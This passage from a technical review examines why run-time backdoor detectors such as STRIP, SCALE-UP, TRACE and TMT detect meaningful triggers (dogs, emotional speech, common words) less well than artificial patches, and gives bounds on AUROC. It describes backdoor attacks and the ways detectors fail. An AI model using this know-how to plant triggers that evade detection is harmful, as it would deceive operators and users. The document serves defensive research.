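| TeCo | 0.088 | 0.103 | 0.130 | 0.048 |

Whether a trigger is meaningful doesn't predict these results very well. STRIP perfectly detected an everyday sound, which is meaningful, but a room echo, which isn't, was as hard for STRIP to detect as emotional speech. The scores fit much better with how each trigger changes the recording. The beep and the everyday sound are laid over it, while emotion and echo change all of it.

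The last two rows show that a single low score can be misleading. SCALE-UP performed at chance on emotional speech, but also on the beep. Wang and colleagues explain that the speech model adjusts the volume of every recording before processing it, which cancels out the change SCALE-UP makes. On another speech model without this step, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98 against an artificial tone.

TeCo's result was the opposite of what was expected, because its distortions disturbed benign speech more than they disturbed the triggers. Reversing its score would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87 on emotional speech, but lower it from 0.85 to 0.15 on an ultrasonic trigger.

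The benign recordings in these tests are of people reading audiobooks, while the emotional ones have had their pitch and rhythm altered to convey an emotion. A detector could therefore respond partly to traces of the alteration. A stricter test would include benign recordings altered in the same way to convey a different emotion. The paper doesn't state how many recordings the AUROCs are based on, so their precision is hard to judge.

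Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. STEP caught every one that still activated the backdoor. This test covered the beep, the everyday sound and the echo, but not emotional speech. The 180 new recordings came from only 60 originals, and the result doesn't include a false positive rate for benign speech recorded in the same room.

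### Ordinary objects in photographs

An object detector is a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. It does not detect backdoors. A backdoor can make it report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that activates when a person and an umbrella appear together. Both are common, and an unedited photograph of them can trigger the backdoor.

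TRACE, a detection method, blends the photograph with various backgrounds and records how much the model's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a trigger object varies less than confidence in a benign one, which depends partly on the object's surroundings. For example, a car is easier to recognise on a road than in the sky. TRACE also adds objects to the picture, which tends to change the model's results more when the input contains a trigger.

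Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE and STRIP on YOLO, an object detector, with photographs from the COCO dataset. I assume that CIB in the table is the attack triggered by objects appearing together, and that DC is the attack from *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), in which a T-shirt hides its wearer from the object detector.

| Trigger | AUROC of TRACE | AUROC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern that makes a false object appear | 0.913 | 0.729 |
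| Fixed pattern that makes an object disappear | 0.880 | 0.503 |
| Ordinary objects appearing together (CIB) | 0.817 | 0.578 |
| T-shirt (DC) | 0.968 | 0.493 |

If those labels are right, TRACE detected the T-shirt better than either artificial pattern. STRIP was at chance on the T-shirt, but also on the fixed pattern that made objects disappear. Somebody has to wear the T-shirt, so it is closer to a staged trigger than to the dog.

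TRACE's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.817 on the objects that appear together, which are a better match for the dog. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this drop would more than halve the share of triggered photographs caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate, from 34 to 15 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some benign objects behave like triggers. Stop signs, for example, all have the same shape and colour, so the model recognises them confidently on any background. To avoid false alarms, TRACE compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its class and ignores the object if the match is close. This is sensible when the trigger is a strange pattern, but it might make TRACE ignore the trigger if an attacker used a stop sign.

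### Prompts and robots

The results for image generators and robots are just as mixed. SET did worse against phrases made of common prompt words, such as "beautiful cat", than against conspicuous text triggers, but it stayed well above chance. In the robot tests in *TMT*, the effect of replacing a white patch with a physical box as the trigger depended on the detector. TrustVLA's AUROC fell sharply, TMT's barely changed and STRIP's improved.

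### When the only figure is the attack success rate

*C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the dog example. It backdoors image classifiers built on CLIP, a widely used model that relates pictures to text. The trigger is a concept that already appears in the photograph, such as an engine or a clock, and the images are unedited.

Hu and colleagues applied SCALE-UP and measured how often the attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 1.1 per cent for the *BadNets* patch, but only from 100 to 92.2 per cent when the trigger was a concept. These figures can't be converted into AUROCs. Guo and colleagues evaluated SCALE-UP with AUROC, so a direct comparison would have been possible.

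At one threshold, SCALE-UP caught 98.9 per cent of the images with the patch and 7.8 per cent of those with the concept, assuming that the system blocks every flagged image and the attack always works on the rest. Whether 7.8 per cent is better than guessing depends on the false positive rate, which the attack success rate after blocking doesn't include.

Even with both rates, AUROC would often remain uncertain. Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate at the chosen threshold. The ROC curve passes through that point and never goes down, so its height is between 0 and $t$ to the left of the point and between $t$ and 1 to the right. The area under it therefore satisfies

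$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

Hu and colleagues don't report $f$, but we can estimate it from the clean accuracy, which also fell when they applied SCALE-UP. For the table, we assume that they counted every blocked image as a failed attack if it was triggered and as a wrong answer if it was benign.

| Dataset | Trigger | Working attacks that SCALE-UP stopped | Correct benign answers lost |
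|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 98.9% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Concept | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Concept | 3.9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 99.2% | 12.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Concept | 11.3% | 9.4% |

If we use the last column as an estimate of $f$, SCALE-UP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.96 for the patch, but could be from 0.07 to 0.96 for the concept trigger. At this threshold, SCALE-UP stopped concept images only slightly more often than benign ones. This fits the claim that it has almost no information about the concept trigger, but a different threshold might have given a better result.

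The number of triggered images was also small. A photograph counted as triggered if it showed the concept as strongly as the top 1 per cent of training images, so roughly 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images should qualify. The paper's success rates for other concepts, such as 98.92 and 99.08 per cent, fit this estimate, since they match one failure in 93 and one in 109. SCALE-UP would then have stopped about eight concept images on CIFAR-10, compared with the four or five expected from a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent.

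The CIFAR-10 result has a more serious problem. The figures for the undefended model match a run in which "Airplane" was both the trigger concept and the attacker's target label. If Hu and colleagues used this run, most of the triggered images were probably photographs of aeroplanes, and the backdoor made the model label them as aeroplanes, as a clean model would. The 92.2 per cent would then mainly show that SCALE-UP does not flag ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, as it should not.

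On the other two datasets, the undefended figures match runs with different trigger concepts, "Back" and "Horse". Attack success on these datasets was still 92.6 and 83.0 per cent after SCALE-UP, so I give these results more weight than the CIFAR-10 result.

It isn't entirely clear which version of SCALE-UP produced these numbers, because the appendix describes the method backwards, treating stable predictions as a sign of a clean image. The appendix also contains text copied from an AI chatbot's interface, so its description may not match the code. The code probably implemented the method correctly, because a reversed detector would not have stopped nearly every patch attack.

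But SCALE-UP also reduced the success rate of a warped trigger on CIFAR-10 from 98.5 to 0.7 per cent, with little loss of clean accuracy. In earlier tests by Hou and colleagues, which used a different network, its AUROC against the same attack was only 0.672. SCALE-UP was therefore unusually effective against artificial triggers in the later experiment, which widens the contrast with concepts.

### Claims that filters cannot work

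Papers that introduce semantic backdoors often argue that defences based on the input can't detect them. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attack models that describe photographs. One of their attacks makes a model add a fixed phrase to its description whenever a chosen concept, such as a dog, appears in the picture. They write that relying on natural content makes the activation "invisible to input-based defenses".

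They tested one defence, an auto-encoder, which is a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. Redrawing tends to remove small artificial marks, and it stopped the attacks that relied on added patterns. The concept attack still worked, as expected, because a good copy of a photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

An auto-encoder used in this way doesn't give inputs a suspicion score, so the experiment has no AUROC. It does suggest that a detector would miss concept triggers if it reconstructed each image with the auto-encoder and flagged the image when the model's answer changed. The answer would often change for an image with a patch, but it would stay the same for a benign image and for one with the concept trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether a detector that reads the model's activations would also fail.

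Triggers that aren't concepts can also survive this treatment. When Hu and colleagues tested an auto-encoder on CIFAR-10, the concept attack still succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, and an attack whose trigger looked like a reflection in glass succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time. A sample-specific trigger still succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time against ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads its edges.

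Yao and colleagues similarly argue that their advertising backdoor leaves "no anomalous signal to filter", because users share pictures and ask for recommendations anyway. Neither of the defences named in the paper's summary, instruction-based filtering and further training on clean data, removed the backdoor without making the model much less useful.

That result is about removing a backdoor, so it doesn't show how an input-level detector would rank triggered and benign requests. The argument is convincing for a filter that looks only at the input, since a photograph of a pizza with a request for a restaurant is normal. It is weaker for a defender who can also see how the model processes the request, because the computation that produces the slogan may leave a detectable trace.

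### An ordinary word that a detector traced

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) offers some evidence that such traces can exist. It studies backdoors that an attacker builds into a model's structure so that a trigger word redirects the model's internal representations. The detector learns how these representations normally change from layer to layer and flags inputs that deviate from this pattern.

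With BLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4 per cent), with a false positive rate of 9.93 per cent. The inequality above puts its AUROC between 0.83 and 0.99. The detector clearly does much better than chance, although a service that refused one in ten legitimate requests would annoy its users.

With another model, Qwen3-VL, the trigger was the word "image" or "images", which are very common in questions about pictures. The investigators looked for the part of the input that had most influenced the detector and identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases. This figure measures how well they could trace an alarm to its cause. It isn't a true positive rate, and it doesn't include false alarms on benign questions.

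This example shows that a common trigger can be detected. But it may be weak evidence about backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data, because a component that someone has added to redirect the model's representations could leave a much clearer trace than a learned association between dogs and a slogan.

### Detectors that fail without a semantic trigger

A detector can also fail for reasons unrelated to meaningful content. Kou and colleagues tested STRIP on their screenshot-reading agents. When an icon in the corner made the agent click a fixed place, STRIP flagged 93.7 per cent of triggered steps, with false alarms on 1.1 per cent of clean steps. For each of the four other attacks, it flagged at most 16.9 per cent of triggered steps.

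All five triggers were artificial. In one of the four difficult cases, the attacker used the same icon but made the agent type text instead of clicking. In another, the icon appeared at a random position and the agent clicked the icon itself. The drop from 93.7 to at most 16.9 per cent is about as steep as any reported for semantic triggers. If one of these attacks had used a meaningful object, it would have been easy to attribute the drop to that object.

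The type of model can also affect a detector's score. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) reports that STRIP scored below 0.55 in 11 of 19 tests on CLIP. If STRIP scored low on a CLIP model with a concept trigger, we would therefore need a patch-trigger result from the same model to tell whether the trigger type mattered. Hu and colleagues' SCALE-UP results include this comparison, which is one of their strengths.

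Detectors have also been tested on image segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, pavement or person. Researchers call this task "semantic segmentation" because of the labels, whether or not the trigger is semantic. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that STRIP and TeCo couldn't reliably separate triggered from benign images for these models. Beatrix, which looks for unusual statistics in a model's internal features, had an AUROC of around 0.5.

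A likely reason STRIP failed is that a backdoor in a segmentation model may change only part of the output. To get one score per image, the experimenters combined the entropy of the predictions at all the pixels. Suppose the backdoor relabels a cyclist who fills 2 per cent of the picture, and the trigger lowers the entropy of those pixels by 1 bit each. The average over the picture then falls by only 0.02 bits, which normal variation between street scenes could easily hide.

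This explanation works less well for Beatrix, because the experimenters calculated its score from the features of a particular class. Something else about segmentation may also make detection difficult, or Beatrix may be badly suited to the task.

### Results on meaningful triggers

The table also includes each detector's result on an artificial trigger, where available. The last column gives the number of triggered test inputs, and a dash marks a missing figure.

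| Detector and setting | Meaningful trigger | Measure | Value | Value for an artificial trigger | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, speech | Emotional speech | AUROC | 0.766 | 1.000 | – |
| STEP, speech | Emotional speech | AUROC | 0.977 | 1.000 | – |
| TRACE, object detection | Objects appearing together | AUROC | 0.817 | 0.880 to 0.913 | – |
| TRACE, object detection | T-shirt | AUROC | 0.968 | 0.880 to 0.913 | – |
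| STRIP, object detection | Objects appearing together | AUROC | 0.578 | 0.503 to 0.729 | – |
| STRIP, object detection | T-shirt | AUROC | 0.493 | 0.503 to 0.729 | – |
| SET, picture generator | Phrase such as "beautiful cat" | AUROC | 0.834 | 0.996 to 0.999 | – |
| STRIP, robot | Physical box | AUROC | 0.940 | 0.770 | – |
| TrustVLA, robot | Physical box | AUROC | 0.268 | 1.000 | – |
| TMT, robot | Physical box | AUROC | 0.983 | 1.000 | – |
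| SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | Concept, probably "Airplane" | Attack success after filtering | 92.2% | 1.1% | about 100 (estimate) |
| SCALE-UP, CIFAR-100 | Concept, probably "Back" | Attack success after filtering | 92.6% | 0.3% | – |
| SCALE-UP, Tiny-ImageNet | Concept, probably "Horse" | Attack success after filtering | 83.0% | 0.8% | – |
| Internal-state detector, BLIP | Trigger word | True positive rate at 9.93% false positives | 92.4% | – | 1,500 |
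| Tracing of alarms, Qwen3-VL | The word "image" or "images" | Share traced to the right word | 99.8% | – | 500 |

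## Why does separation fall when the trigger is ordinary content?

Detectors often score lower on meaningful triggers than on artificial ones, though the size of the drop varies a lot. There are several possible causes. Triggered and benign inputs may be too alike for any detector to tell apart. The defender may not know which content is the trigger. The backdoored model may respond to the trigger much as it responds to other content. The test may also count some triggered inputs as benign, which lowers AUROC even if the detector works perfectly. Distinguishing these causes matters because a better detector would help with only some of them.

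### How much the inputs overlap

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector can distinguish human text from AI text when the two overlap. The proof works for any two groups, including triggered and benign inputs.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV). A survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $P$ is the distribution of triggered inputs and $Q$ that of benign ones, then

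$$\text{TV} = \max_E\,|P(E) - Q(E)|$$

An event $E$ can be any set of inputs, such as photographs with more grass than sky. If 40 per cent of triggered photographs and 35 per cent of benign ones belong to that set, the difference is 0.05. TV is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under $P$, and its false positive rate is the probability under $Q$. The two rates can therefore differ by at most TV, and neither can exceed 1:

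$$\text{TPR} \le \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\ 1)$$

This puts a ceiling on the ROC curve. The ceiling starts at a height of TV on the left, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The region above it is a triangle whose two short sides have length $1-\text{TV}$, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac12 + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | AUROC of any detector is at most | AUROC of the best detector is at least | Triggered inputs caught at a 1% false positive rate, at most |
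|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 0.525 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.550 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 91% |

The third column comes from the best possible detector, which ranks each input by how much more likely it is under $P$ than under $Q$. At one threshold, its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by exactly TV. Its ROC curve never falls below the straight lines from that point to the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the area under the curve is at least $\frac12 + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$.

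Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which the best detector exactly reaches the upper limit, so the formula can't be tightened in general. In most cases, though, the best detector falls below the limit. For example, if the scores follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, TV is 0.38 and the limit is 0.81, but the best AUROC is 0.76.

The limit also applies to detectors that read a model's activations, because the model computes those from the input. For example, the inputs with an activation score above 0.7 form a set of inputs, and the definition of TV covers every such set. The limit also holds for detectors that use random overlays, such as STRIP, because the inequality holds for each random choice and therefore on average.

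TV for the dog trigger depends on which photographs count as benign. If every triggered photograph contains a dog and no benign one does, the set of photographs with dogs has probability 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so TV is 1, as it is for the white square, and the limit allows a perfect detector. But if the defender wants to separate an attacker's dog photographs from ordinary customers' dog photographs, TV could be close to 0, and then no detector could do much better than chance.

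The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector has an AUROC of $A$, TV is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$, apart from sampling error. In the robot tests with a physical box, TrustVLA scored 0.268 and TMT scored 0.983. TMT's result implies a TV of at least 0.82, so overlap between clean and triggered inputs can't explain TrustVLA's low score. The same reasoning applies to the emotional-speech trigger, where one half of the STEP detector scored 0.566 and the other 0.944. However, both tests used content that someone had added or altered, and unedited inputs might overlap more.

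### Pooling several inputs

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this limit is too pessimistic in practice, because a defender often has more than one sample. For example, someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts.

Suppose the defender has $n$ independent inputs and knows that they all come from the same group. The relevant distance is then between the distributions of whole batches, which they write as

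$$\text{TV}(P^{\otimes n}, Q^{\otimes n}) = 1 - \exp\big(-nI + o(n)\big)$$

Here $P^{\otimes n}$ is the distribution of $n$ independent draws from $P$, and the Chernoff information $I$ measures how different $P$ and $Q$ are. The correction $o(n)$ becomes small relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. If $P$ and $Q$ differ at all, the distance and the limit on AUROC both approach 1 as the batch grows. The batch size needed grows with $1/\text{TV}^2$, so halving TV from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly quadruples it.

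In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, pooling two independent passages would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81. The classifier for pairs may have learned something that the single-passage classifier hadn't, so a gain this large is probably not typical.

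Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document are related, and a teacher can't easily ask a student to write the same assignment several times. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to related samples, but a defender then needs more samples.

For the app, pooling would mean judging a customer's whole account. Suppose an attacker sends only photographs of dogs, while 5 per cent of ordinary photographs contain one. Ordinary customers may also send several dog photographs in a row, because people who own dogs photograph them often. Three in a row is therefore more common than the 1 in 8,000 expected if ordinary photographs were independent, which makes it weaker evidence of an attack. The defender would also have to know that dogs are the trigger to count them.

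Even when pooling works, it identifies a suspicious account only after the app has responded to several of its photographs, whereas an input-level detector has to classify the first one. If the attacker's photographs come from the same distribution as those of ordinary dog owners, TV stays at 0 for a batch of any size.

### Knowing which content matters

Photographs with dogs are easy to distinguish from photographs without them. If an ordinary dog recogniser finds 95 per cent of dogs and wrongly reports one in 2 per cent of other photographs, its AUROC is at least 0.93. A trigger-aware detector, built with knowledge of the trigger, would therefore do well on a semantic trigger such as a dog, which a trigger-agnostic detector might miss completely.

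A calculation shows how much this knowledge helps. Suppose each photograph shows a dog, a car, a beach, a pizza or a clock, all equally common. Suppose also that a detector scores photographs by their content, without using the suspect model, and ranks them in that order from most to least suspicious.

| If the trigger is | AUROC |
|---|---|
| a dog | 1.00 |
| a car | 0.75 |
| a beach | 0.50 |
| a pizza | 0.25 |
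| a clock | 0.00 |

The average AUROC across possible trigger concepts is exactly 0.5, however the detector ranks them. Ranking dogs above clocks helps if dogs are the trigger and hurts equally if clocks are, and the same holds for every pair among 1,000 concepts. A detector of this kind can do well on some semantic triggers only by doing badly on others, so a good result on a single concept is weak evidence that it works in general.

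The white square avoids this problem because ordinary photographs don't contain it. A detector can score all artificial marks as more suspicious than all ordinary content, without having to rank a dog as more or less suspicious than a clock. This explains how FreqDetector, which doesn't use the model, could average 0.888 against pixel-level triggers on CIFAR-10.

To beat an AUROC of 0.5 on average against semantic triggers, a detector therefore has to learn something from the suspect model about which concept is the trigger. It is missing fairly little information, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one concept out of about 1,000.

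A few confirmed examples could help the defender identify the trigger concept. Suppose each of 1,000 concepts appears independently in 5 per cent of photographs, and the defender has three photographs known to set off the backdoor. The chance that a given irrelevant concept appears in all three is 1 in 8,000, so on average only about 0.12 irrelevant concepts would. In real photographs, dogs often appear with leads or in parks, so she would need more examples to separate these concepts. But a trigger-agnostic defender has to catch the first triggered input without any confirmed examples. TMT had a similar advantage in the robot tests, where its results on new tasks depended on an earlier confirmed incident.

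### A planted trigger as one feature among many

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Most defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can distinguish planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack.

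A backdoored model can behave like one trained on unaltered data, as two ImageNet examples show. In the first, an attacker adds pictures of cats wearing hats, all correctly labelled as cats, to the training data. The model learns to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushes it towards "cat". In the second, nobody alters the training data, but ImageNet's ordinary photographs of tennis balls are enough to make a model label other pictures "tennis ball" when a ball appears in them.

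Detection may still be possible, but every method relies on an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues list several assumptions from earlier work, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples have distinctive activations, and point out that each method fails when its assumption is false. The hats, for example, are too large for a method that looks for small triggers.

They propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the given label on examples with feature $\phi$, averaged over models trained on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

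$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. A feature's strength is how much one more example of it changes what the model learns. One more photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve recognition of that breed, while one more photograph of the sky changes very little. They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one first.

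They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, usually training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned, they estimated the trigger's strength at each example. These estimates separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven settings, but only 0.609 in the eighth. The eighth dataset contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more to a random half had almost no effect. When they trained on smaller subsets, the AUROC rose to 0.993. An effective trigger can therefore have almost no measured strength if the model has already learned it fully.

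A real defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so the detection algorithm searches for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another. Its AUROC was between 0.744 and 0.955, lower than the informed estimate in every setting, and the largest drop was from 0.980 to 0.744. These drops may come partly from the search, which is approximate, but they give some idea of how much AUROC falls when the defender doesn't know the trigger, even with standard attacks.

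The algorithm was more useful than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.744. In that setting, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the training examples raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 50 to 84 per cent, so most of the harmful examples must have been near the top of the ranking.

A run-time defender has no training set to search and can't retrain the model thousands of times. The closest equivalent available to her is the dominance assumption, which holds that the trigger almost alone determines the output. This assumption fails when a dog in a photograph causes the model to add a slogan to an otherwise normal answer. The dog may be the strongest cause of the slogan, but the rest of the photograph still determines most of the output.

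### When the model uses the trigger anyway

An image model has to recognise dogs whether or not it has a backdoor, so a backdoor triggered by a dog can use features the model already computes and add only a link from them to the payload. Detecting a white square in the corner, by contrast, serves little purpose in a model without a backdoor.

When the trigger is ordinary content, the response to a disturbance is less informative. Suppose a perturbation test brightens a photograph of a dog until the dog is hard to see. A clean model's answer changes because it no longer recognises the dog. The backdoored model's answer changes for the same reason, and the slogan it was trained to add disappears too. The answer for a photograph of a cat also changes at about the same brightness. A square trigger stands out because it survives the brightening and keeps producing its payload.

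Masking has the same weakness. Covering the square suddenly changes the model's output in a way that has nothing to do with the visible scene. Covering the dog also changes the output a lot, but so does covering the main subject of any other photograph.

Ordinary content can also make a backdoor's effect harder to detect by making benign scores vary more. Suppose a backdoor raises the suspicion score by 3 units, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.98, and the detector catches 75 per cent of triggered inputs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If the score also depends on what the photograph shows, and this adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3, the total standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{1+9} = 3.16$. The 3-unit increase is now only 0.95 standard deviations, so the AUROC falls to 0.75 and the detector catches about 8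 per cent of triggered inputs at the same false positive rate.

Natural features can act like planted ones even in a clean model. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) added a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak to photographs of hummingbirds. The patch made a clean ImageNet model label 78 per cent of the hummingbirds as juncos. The researchers call this a natural backdoor, because it comes from a real difference between the two classes.

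Natural backdoors cause many false alarms when defenders scan whole models. *EX-RAY* used models from TrojAI, a competition to identify backdoored networks. In one round, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. ABS, a scanner that searches for a pattern that can change a model's labels, wrongly flagged over 400 of these clean models when it searched for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels. Limiting the search to small patterns reduced the false alarms, but a search limited in this way would also miss triggers as large as an ordinary object.

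Simply comparing activations can fail to distinguish a natural trigger from a planted one. In the two models that *EX-RAY* uses as an illustration, the distance between a triggered image's activations and those of its new class was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the planted one, although the natural trigger might be expected to produce the smaller distance. When the comparison included only the neurons that an attribution method rated as important, the distances were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. Two models are too few to show how often the comparison fails.

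EX-RAY instead finds the features that distinguish the original class from the target class, and checks whether the suspected trigger consists of the same features. A beak distinguishes juncos from hummingbirds, so the method treats that trigger as natural. It removed 78 to 100 per cent of ABS's false alarms, but raised the number of missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent. The method also needs a suspected trigger and two classes to compare, and a backdoor that adds a slogan after a correct answer has no obvious pair of classes.

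Overlapping responses therefore limit particular tests, but not necessarily every possible detector. A detector that measures how answers change under brightening may miss the link from "dog" to the slogan, while one that reads the right layer might find it.

### Dogs in the benign set

Mislabeled test data can explain some of the apparent failure. If the trigger is a dog, a researcher who collects benign photographs at random may overlook that some contain one. Those photographs activate the backdoor, so a good detector gives them high scores, but these scores count as mistakes because the photographs are labeled benign.

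Suppose a share $\pi$ of the benign inputs contain the trigger and score like any other triggered input. Let $A$ be the detector's AUROC against benign inputs that really are free of the trigger. A random triggered input beats a mislabelled one half the time, counting ties as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-\pi)A + \frac{\pi}{2}$$

With $A = 0.95$ and $\pi = 0.3$, this gives 0.665 + 0.15 = 0.815, so the detector looks much worse even though it hasn't changed.

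The effect is larger at low false positive rates. The detector flags the same share of mislabelled inputs as of triggered ones, so its measured false positive rate is at least $\pi$ times its true positive rate. At a false positive rate of $f$, it can therefore catch at most $f/\pi$ of triggered inputs.

| Share of benign inputs that contain the trigger | AUROC if $A$ = 0.95 | AUROC if $A$ = 1 | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, at most |
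|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.928 | 0.975 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.950 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.815 | 0.850 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.750 | 2% |

Suppose the trigger is a dog, and 5 per cent of benign photographs also contain one. Even a perfect dog recogniser can't distinguish those photographs from triggered ones. Its AUROC is 0.975, but at a 1 per cent false positive rate it will appear to miss at least 80 per cent of triggered photographs.

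Mislabelling alone is unlikely to reduce a good detector to chance, however. To bring an AUROC of 0.95 down to 0.55, 89 per cent of the benign inputs would have to contain the trigger. TRACE's AUROC fell from 0.913 on an artificial pattern to 0.817 on ordinary objects appearing together. Mislabelling could fully explain that drop only if about 23 per cent of the benign photographs contained the same combination of objects. That would be a high share for one combination, so there was probably another cause.

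In an experiment, the researcher knows the trigger, so she can estimate $\pi$ by checking a random sample of the benign inputs by hand. She can then solve the formula for $A$, or remove the mislabelled inputs and recalculate. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't make this correction.

### Inputs that almost contain the trigger

A benign photograph can also activate the backdoor without containing the exact trigger. If the trigger is a dog, a fox, a soft toy or a statue of a dog might be enough. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Chang, Kanhere and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such near-triggers activate the backdoor in models that answer questions about pictures.

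Their triggers were a small icon and a short piece of text in the image, and the payload was the answer "clown". They tested two slightly different versions of each trigger. The table gives the share of images that produced the payload when 3 per cent of the training examples were poisoned.

| Image contains | Icon | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| First near-trigger | 99.2% | 90.4% |
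| Second near-trigger | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Neither | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The backdoor responded in nearly the same way to the trigger and to similar inputs, but testing on ordinary clean images would not have revealed this. With text, the payload sometimes appeared even when the wording was quite different from the trigger. In a model with 30 per cent poisoning, it appeared more than half the time for text nine character changes away from the trigger.

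These triggers were artificial, so the results don't show how far a backdoor based on dogs would extend to foxes or toys. But a concept usually has a less clear boundary than an exact word. In the concept attack on CLIP, a photograph just below the cutoff for showing the concept would count as benign, even if the model responded to it almost as it did to one just above the cutoff.

Near-triggers lower AUROC in the same way as mislabelled inputs. Suppose one benign image in five contains the second text near-trigger. About 19 per cent of the benign images will then produce the payload, and a detector that detects the payload perfectly will have an AUROC of only about 0.91. Counting those images as false alarms makes little sense, because an operator would want them flagged. Experimenters can avoid this by first running every benign input through the backdoored model and reporting those that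 produce the payload as a separate group.

### Matched inputs and a clean model

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 when the triggered photographs all contain dogs and the benign ones are a random mixture. It may be detecting the backdoor, or it may just give higher scores to animals, outdoor scenes or photographs with one large subject.

Matched benign inputs help distinguish these possibilities. For the dog trigger, they could be photographs of cats and rabbits taken in the same parks and homes with similar cameras. For a trigger that requires both a person and an umbrella, they should include people without umbrellas and umbrellas without people. The benign inputs should also go through the same editing or re-recording as the triggered ones, so that the detector can't rely on traces of the processing.

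A matched test usually gives a lower AUROC because it removes easy differences between triggered and clean inputs. It shows whether the detector responds to something more specific than general content. A test on ordinary traffic is still needed to show how the detector would perform in use.

Matching can't remove the dog, since a photograph with a dog is triggered by definition. The experimenter therefore also needs a clean-model control, trained the same way but without the backdoor. She gives both models the same photographs and calculates AUROC for each. The following values are invented to illustrate the comparison.

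| AUROC with the backdoored model | AUROC with the clean model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | The detector responds to dogs |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | The detector responds to the backdoor |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | The detector responds to neither |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | The backdoor raises the scores of dog photographs, which would otherwise be low |

Chang and colleagues used a control of this kind to check the payload, not to test a detector. In experiments on image editing and robot instructions, models trained only on clean examples never produced the attacker's output, with or without the trigger. This supports the conclusion that training on the poisoned examples caused the behaviour. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests only about 25 test inputs per case. With so few inputs, a true rate of around 11 per cent could still give a result of zero in any one case.

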